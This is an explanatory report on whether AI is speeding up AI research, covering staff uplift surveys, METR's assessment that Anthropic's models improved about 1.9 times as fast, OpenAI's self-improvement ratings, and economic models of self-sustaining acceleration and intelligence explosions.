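The simplest way to measure *uplift*, or how much more people produce by delegating work to AI, is to ask them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, so that extra low-value work would not inflate the figure. It still believes the true uplift was somewhat lower.

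People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date, because the best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with about a working week today. But the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys on this question.

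Part of the error may come from how people average speedups. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half reviewing it and talking to colleagues, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. A week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 weeks, so the engineer gets about 1.8 times as much done. An engineer who averaged the two speedups, ten and one, would instead estimate 5.5. Even if writing code took no time, the uplift could not exceed two. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain why faster coding has made review the bottleneck.

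Other surveys give lower figures than Anthropic's. METR's 2026 survey found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, also based on people's own estimates. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would give up four people must believe that six people with the agents can do at least as much as ten without them, which means an uplift of about 1.7. With Anthropic's fourfold uplift, the same team could lose seven or eight people and still do as much work.

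This method makes people weigh the agents against something they know the value of, but the question was hypothetical and only 101 people answered. Some may have assumed that they would keep older agents, in which case 1.7 is the advantage of the newest agents over older ones, and the uplift compared with no AI is higher.

In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up only 30% of the team's compute. OpenAI's researchers therefore seem to find it harder to do without compute than without colleagues, as would be expected if compute already limited their research more than staffing did.

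OpenAI also formally rates how well each model can help with AI research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement as one of three dangerous capabilities that the company tracks, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a highly capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with the help they had in 2024. None of the GPT-5.6 models met that standard in July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four months later, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched with it, did not reach High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports.

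OpenAI put nearly the same comparison to 28 of its researchers, and 27 said they would rather have its newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This implies only a modest uplift, since an extra engineer for every researcher would at most double the staff. The rating is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product. The 2025 framework reserves the Critical rating for a superhuman AI research scientist, or for AI that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

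## Whether AI's help has made AI progress faster

A laboratory whose researchers get twice as much done with AI may not improve its models twice as fast. Some of the improvement comes from larger training runs, and extra ideas help less when there are too few chips to test them. Showing that AI has sped up AI progress requires evidence that models are improving faster than before and that AI is the reason.

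The best evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and judged that AI probably caused most of the speedup. But Anthropic censored much of the evidence, and OpenAI's figures for roughly the same period show a much smaller change.

### How much extra work it takes to double progress

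Suppose again that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In natural logarithms, compute contributes 1.61 to each year's growth and algorithms 1.10, for a total of 2.71. If AI helps researchers find better algorithms but doesn't change how fast the company adds chips, doubling the total to 5.42 would require algorithms to contribute 3.81, which means improving about 3.5 times as fast.

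Research labour, including the work AI does, would have to grow even more. Suppose 1% more labour makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 3.5 times as fast would take about 12 times the labour.

| Research labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
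| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.4× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2× |

The elasticity of 0.5 is only an example. With an elasticity of 0.8, about five times the labour would be enough. If algorithmic efficiency already grows tenfold a year, algorithms account for more of the total, and about seven times the labour would be enough even with an elasticity of 0.5.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate how much labour has increased. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity, so his starting assumption may be too generous. Even if he is right, doubling labour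 would speed up overall progress by only about 17%, according to the table.

Some forecasts for 2026 were in that range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's team also thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute.

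### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, they saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area of training. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and let them interview the staff involved.

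The data covered models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how many points a year the index gained before and after October 2025. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives an invented example in which the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, so the pace has doubled. The actual ratio was 1.9, which means Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

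News reports give two different ranges for this result because METR published two. The first, 1.5 to 2.8, is a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the index's growth rates. The second comes from METR's broader judgement, based on all the evidence it had seen, that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports. Most of the METR staff on the project now hold this view, but they still disagree among themselves.

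METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, was unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than that baseline, the ratio of the new pace to the old would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The result also covers only well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* as those that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. But METR found signs that the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work, so the bias could run in either direction.

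The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule out that reading. Anthropic's figures from the spring do fit a single jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above an earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only about one point above the trend.

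### Why more training compute cannot explain it

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. When compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds the same number of points to the index every year, so compute could have made the line steeper only if its growth rate had risen.

That growth rate would have had to rise sharply. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that Epoch's index rises about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e. If Anthropic's index behaves the same way and used to rise 14 points a year, then at 1.9 times that pace it gains an extra 12.6 points a year. Compute alone could account for those extra points only if it grew about 35-fold a year instead of fivefold. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and would have noticed a change that large.

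Other inputs could still have contributed, since Anthropic may have hired faster, run more experiments or bought better data. METR gives factors other than AI as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration.

### The missing evidence

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

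Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details about the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

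Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence supports a stronger case than the public evidence does. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

METR also depends on AI companies for free access to their models, although it takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and a reputation for fast progress could appeal to investors. However, McCandlish says that work on the assessment began earlier in the year.

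### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but calls the figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of total progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at a pace of about 1.18, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

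Nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI in October 2026, so METR had to infer this share. Its public evidence is mostly what Anthropic's employees said. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

In the table, doubling overall progress takes exactly 12 times the labour, but the match is a coincidence of the assumptions. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

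Anthropic's earlier surveys had drawn similar criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question behind its fourfold figure and how long respondents had spent answering it. Redwood also asked for the company's own estimate of a precisely defined quantity, such as how much faster research labour had become.

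The interviews are more useful than the polls, because an interviewer can ask what someone did with the AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, though it saw signs that this may change soon. Even without such contributions, progress can speed up a lot if assistants let each researcher test several ideas in the time it used to take to test one, while people still make all the main decisions.

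The timing is a bigger problem for the 80% figure. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first accelerated in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. For METR to be right, those other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew to replace them. This is possible, but a single growth rate fitted to the whole period since October 2025 can't show it.

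If AI is now the main cause of the speedup, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, whereas a one-time improvement in methods would more likely produce a burst followed by a return to the old pace. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### Anthropic's own lower estimates

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

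Most of the difference comes from the data and the definition. METR says its 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included newer, unreleased models. The 1.7 is also well inside METR's confidence interval, so the two numbers don't conflict.

Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the present with the past. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's numbers imply that progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is also less than double. Anthropic could therefore deny a twofold speed-up from AI while its models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

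METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day as its assessment. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. She went further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against the policy.

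### Progress also sped up before coding agents existed

The strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration is that a similar one happened earlier without AI's help. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code ten months later, and METR's trial in early 2025 still found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

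Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. For each, Epoch fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch attributes it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People had therefore nearly doubled the pace of progress by finding a better way to train and use models. A similar discovery in late 2025 could have caused a second acceleration, whether or not AI helped to make it.

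METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after the 2024 acceleration. The 1.9 is therefore a further increase on a pace that was already high by historical standards. That answers the objection that nothing new has happened since 2024, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. To rule out a new training method as the cause, METR would have to explain what changed inside Anthropic in late 2025, and Anthropic withheld that kind of detail.

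### Todd's four explanations

Before the November report, Todd considered four explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The new evidence affects each differently.

He first pointed out that one result hardly changes a trend, and that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. The first objection no longer applies, because the estimate now includes the new internal models and doesn't depend on a single model. The second is still plausible. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader because it already knows what is possible, and its growth should slow once it catches up.

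Todd's next explanation was that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that five times the training compute adds about 10 points, more than enough to explain Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8. Todd reasoned that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute that fast, so this would only have brought later progress forward, and slower growth should have followed. But adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. That result and METR's finding on training compute make this explanation much weaker, at least for the period as a whole.

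The third possibility was that models were learning general skills for working as agents, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, which would help on many benchmarks at once. Todd thought this kind of acceleration would continue. METR's report barely affects this explanation. Its index favours tasks with checkable answers, where such skills would raise scores the most. Scores could rise this way even if AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help.

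Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Todd doubted this because he thought their productivity had probably not risen enough to speed up progress much. METR now thinks AI's help is the main cause of the acceleration, but that progress has doubled in speed rather than tripled. Todd has also become more willing to expect rapid automation. Mowshowitz quotes him extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it by the end of that year.

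### Naam's objection about real work

Ramez Naam is sceptical because he thinks that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real jobs, and that OpenAI's figures on real work show slower growth than the benchmarks do. If he is right on both points, a faster rise in benchmark scores does not prove that useful capability has accelerated.

METR's report is consistent with the first premise, since METR itself names the focus on checkable tasks as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. The report doesn't address the second premise, which concerns another company. But it weakens a stronger conclusion someone might draw from Naam's case, that AI progress isn't accelerating by any measure. Naam's evidence of slower growth covers only four months.

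Naam's argument is also consistent with AI speeding up AI research. Much of that research consists of well-specified tasks with measurable results, such as making training code run faster. Models could improve quickly at these tasks, and so help build better models, while their progress on the messier work of other professions stayed slow.

### Why OpenAI's figures show so little change

OpenAI delegates a great deal of research to AI, but its capability scores show only a small acceleration. The internal index in its November report has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the best public models. Over part of that period, from May to October, OpenAI researchers' use of agents grew 11-fold.

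A small speed-up is roughly what we would expect from the table. Under its assumptions, the 1.7-fold uplift implied by OpenAI's staff survey would speed up overall progress by only about 12%.

The average since August 2025 could also hide a larger, more recent change. For example, OpenAI's index would average 16.4 points a year if it rose at 14 points a year for nine months and then at about 21, or 1.5 times as fast, for the five months in which agent use took off. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with a substantial speed-up since the spring, but they don't demonstrate one.

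Anthropic's acceleration hasn't shown up in the public record, which is harder to explain. At 1.9 times a pace of 14 points a year, its index score would rise by nearly 27 points a year and gain about 13 points on a rival that kept to the old pace. Yet in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall on Epoch's index than Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have started far enough behind to spend most of the year catching up, or its lead may exist only in models it hasn't released. If the acceleration is real and extends beyond Anthropic's own benchmarks, releasing those models should push the public record well above Epoch's trend line of 14 points a year.

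## Whether AI progress could continue without more human effort

Anthropic's models have recently improved almost twice as fast as before, but the company has also kept adding staff and chips. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean progress kept speeding up with both held fixed. No leading laboratory has tested this, so researchers calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to sustain acceleration, then estimate how strong it is now.

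Cunningham and colleagues reduce the requirement to a single inequality. With their numbers, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. But several of those numbers are close to guesses, and some other plausible values reverse the result.

### The condition

The derivation starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly improvement in A = Lᵃ × Aˢ

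Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent a is the elasticity of the improvement with respect to labour, and s is its elasticity with respect to efficiency. Past discoveries can make later ones easier, which raises s, or leave only the hard problems, which lowers it.

The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A. With labour fixed, this rate rises only if the improvement grows by a larger percentage than A does. For example, if efficiency is 100 and improves by 50 a year, its growth rate is 50%. The table shows what happens once efficiency has doubled to 200.

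| Elasticity of improvement to efficiency | Yearly improvement at 200 | Growth rate at 200 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 35% | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | exponential |
| 1.2 | 115 | 57% | self-sustaining acceleration |

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers.

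AI adds a second route from efficiency to further improvement. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, u the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and e the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when effort rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product e × u × c. Adding the old direct effect gives the total elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if

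s + e × u × c > 1

Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives a form that is easier to estimate:

[e / (1 − s)] × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the part in square brackets the return to research. It combines how much extra effort helps with how fast ideas get harder to find, and past growth rates are enough to estimate it. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The return to research then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

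This assumes that people, AI agents and experimental compute all feed into one quantity called research effort, so that data from years when people did the research can stand in for data from years when AI does it. The condition also leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which can pay for more chips.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have laboratory staff and compute, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. Each e-fold (2.7-fold) rise in compute comes with a gain of 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that an equal rise in algorithmic efficiency adds as much. One ECI point then takes about 15% more efficiency (1/6.5).

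With a return of 1, getting 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, which is enough to produce the next point.

The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first Claude Code. Nobody had shown by then that AI made researchers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026, which implies growth of about 9% per point. At that strength, one extra ECI point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The feedback therefore more than doubles the initial improvement but does not sustain itself.

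The table repeats the calculation with other uplifts. The strength of the loop is the natural logarithm of the uplift, divided by the gap in ECI points and multiplied by 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1.

| Uplift | ECI gap | Extra effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (low end of METR's 2026 survey) | 16 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2× (high end of the same survey) | 16 | 4% | 0.28 |
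| 4× (Anthropic's spring survey) | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12× (Anthropic's autumn polls), old gap | 16 | 16% | 1.01 |
| 12×, gap at 14 points a year | 23 | 11% | 0.70 |
| 12×, gap at Anthropic's recent pace | 36 | 7% | 0.45 |

The twelvefold figure comes from the informal Slack polls that METR considers very weak evidence. It just passes the threshold when combined with the 16-point gap, but combining them is wrong because the staff were rating a newer and more capable model. The last two rows estimate the gap in October 2026, 20 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One assumes growth of 14 points a year throughout, and the other assumes nearly double that rate since October 2025. A twelvefold uplift is too small for either gap, and even the smaller one, 23 points, would require an uplift of about 34 times.

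However, an average over 20 months can hide a recent change, and acceleration depends on how much uplift the latest point of capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect this amount to rise over time, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the same polls, the estimated uplift from the newest internal model was twice that from Claude Mythos 5, released a few months earlier. A doubling passes the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 ECI points apart, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or two months at Anthropic's recent pace. Whether the polls imply that the threshold has been passed therefore depends on the gap between the two models, which nobody outside the company can check.

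### How easily the verdict changes

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is also a weak input. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% per point to 7%. The fourfold uplift, at 9% per point, would then exceed the threshold.

Another correction has the opposite effect. If training compute has really grown fivefold a year, the rise in the ECI implies that efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year. That would cut the return to research to about 0.5 and double the threshold to 32%.

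The calculation also overstates the gain by treating a person's uplift as a rise in all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

A second way to estimate how much research effort rises as AI improves doesn't rely on surveys. A company can get more research out of AI by running a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Older data on that trade-off imply that one ECI point is worth the same as running 15% to 30% more copies. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For the gain to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half, and if a point is worth only 15%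 more copies, it would have to be the whole budget. No laboratory has published its share. It was probably well below half in 2024, when most research compute went to experiments, but OpenAI's use of agents has grown enormously since then.

In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find none overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid one. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the question, above all how much research effort each new model adds and how much of the research budget is spent on running AI.

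### Ideas that get harder to find

If AI did all the research, acceleration would depend only on whether the return to research was above one. Doubling the AI's efficiency would double the number of AI researchers the same chips could run, so the other two factors in the condition would multiply to one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their toy model, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

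| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed, if it rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, progress slows because the difficulty more than doubles each time the workforce doubles. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the waiting times shrink and add up to eight months, when the toy model reaches infinity.

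Forethought measures the return to research as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson guessed that the true value for AI was between 1 and 4 after adding gains that these studies leave out, such as entirely new capabilities.

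A return above one is not unusual. Davidson had earlier estimated returns of about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computer hardware in general. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips give a similar number, because density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Chip progress never accelerated on its own because denser chips did not add to the number of chip researchers.

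The studies behind the range of 1 to 4 have a serious weakness, because they count researchers as the only input although compute was also growing. Some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from larger experiments. Researchers may also have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and there would be no new scales if hardware were fixed. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stopped growing. That range includes the critical value of one, so it is unclear whether AI progress would accelerate.

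A slowdown would be only partly reassuring, because software could still improve quickly. Suppose full automation cut the time for the first doubling of software to one month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. With a return of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Too few chips for experiments

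How much hardware matters depends on whether research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which here is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above one, the two inputs can largely replace each other. If it is below one, both are necessary, and a shortage of chips would eventually limit what a large number of AI researchers could do.

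According to Whitfill and Wu, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible if this number is above one and returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could have set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

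They estimated the elasticity from the wages, compute prices and staff numbers of the four AI companies in their data, and got two contradictory results. The first version of their model treats all compute as equivalent and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if the price of labour doubled relative to compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per worker. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, counts how many of these a company can run, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

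The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew even faster, so experiments at the frontier became more expensive.

Neither answer deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include salespeople, and the figures for research compute assume that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and a later estimate for the same company and year has experiments using far more compute than final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the results, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. The first version has the better data, but adding the size of the leading models to the calculation made a very large difference, when it should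 have made none if that version were right.

Forethought argues that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and careful researchers waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad designs. AI researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

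The first of these arguments has a gap. An improvement that lets experiments run on a tenth of the compute also lets a company train a leading model ten times as large in effective terms, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the company can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Extrapolation is a better answer, but only if AI becomes better at it than people are. If skill at extrapolating stays fixed, it raises the number of useful experiments once, and the ceiling remains.

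A laboratory could test this directly by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents as the extra labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Spurts that end and gains that stay narrow

Even if the feedback were strong enough today, it might weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help with some parts of building a model more than with others, which would produce a "growth spurt". By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI cannot improve would eventually make up nearly all the cost of training, so further gains elsewhere would hardly reduce it. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

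*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes the start and end of such a spurt with a single quantity, the recursive reproduction number. Like the number that epidemiologists use for infections, it is the size of the follow-on improvement that each improvement causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines it as

R = (potential gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

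Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain survives code review, testing and training. If the same step makes further progress 8% harder, R is 6/8, or 0.75. Each improvement leads to one three-quarters its size, and the effect dies out. If faster review let 90% of the gain through, R would be about 1.1, and each improvement would lead to a larger one, even though the AI was no better. A laboratory could cross the threshold just by reorganising its work. In the basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress but doesn't change R.

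In the same model's reference case, a spurt ends because difficulty rises as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. Halving the remaining distance doubles the difficulty. If R starts at 2.5 and the gain from each step stays constant, R falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and to 0.5 four-fifths of the way there. A new method could raise the limit and start another spurt.

Companies also learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from its rival's, their combined R is 1.1. Feedback can therefore sustain itself across the industry even when it does not within any one company. Calculations based on Anthropic alone omit this effect.

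A different worry is that progress could accelerate in AI research and in little else. The loop depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms, and those could improve much faster than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect this narrow acceleration to come before a broad one, mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. That is consistent with the weak results METR has found on tasks that require judgement. A narrow acceleration would still count as self-sustaining acceleration of AI research. The gains could also spread to other abilities. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn quickly from little data while in use, which would help with almost everything.

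### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training of open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, combines several of these objections in his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research. But he argues that an intelligence explosion also requires that the self-improvement loop needs nothing from outside, that each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and that friction doesn't build up. He expects friction to undermine all three assumptions.

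Part of the friction arises because agents do well only at narrow tasks. They can raise a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In Lambert's experience, more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, people were excited about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

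Each additional agent also adds less. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people benefit from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, people decide who gets the chips. A company may let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on small optimisations, but is unlikely to give them billions for experiments that no person oversees.

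OpenAI's figures fit Lambert's point about the number of agents, since its capability index has risen only slightly faster despite the surge in agent use. METR's finding of a near doubling at Anthropic is evidence against him, since it suggests that AI can speed up progress a great deal despite the friction. The limit on human attention may also be temporary, because agents could take over directing other agents. Lambert expects the same problem to arise with those agents, but he hasn't measured how soon.

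He forecasts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. That is hard to check without specifying a measure of progress, because the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024 while the time horizon has grown exponentially. He also claims, more testably, that agents will be excellent at refining existing methods but won't find the next major one, whereas people came up with reasoning models.

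### Growth without limit needs ever shorter cycles

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord questions another part of the argument, the assumption that every improvement feeds back instantly. In the standard equations, which make this assumption, capability becomes infinite by a fixed date if total elasticity stays above one. In reality, each new system takes time to design, train and test before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

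Each generation adds a finite amount, so growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations occur before then. The time per generation must therefore shrink towards zero.

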